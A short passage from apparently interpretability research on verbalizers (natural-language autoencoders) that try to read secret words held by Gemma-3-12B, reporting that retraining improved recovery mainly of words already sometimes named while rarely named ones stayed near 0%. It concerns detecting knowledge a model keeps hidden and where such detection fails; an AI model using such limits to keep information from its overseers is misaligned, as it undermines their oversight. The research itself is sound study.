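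A verbalizer can also keep failing on some easily named words after more training. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues retrained the NLA for Gemma-3-12B, it improved mainly on secret words that it had already named occasionally. Words that it had almost never named remained close to 0%, so a single verbalizer's failure to improve with training isn't enough to show that a target is ineffable.
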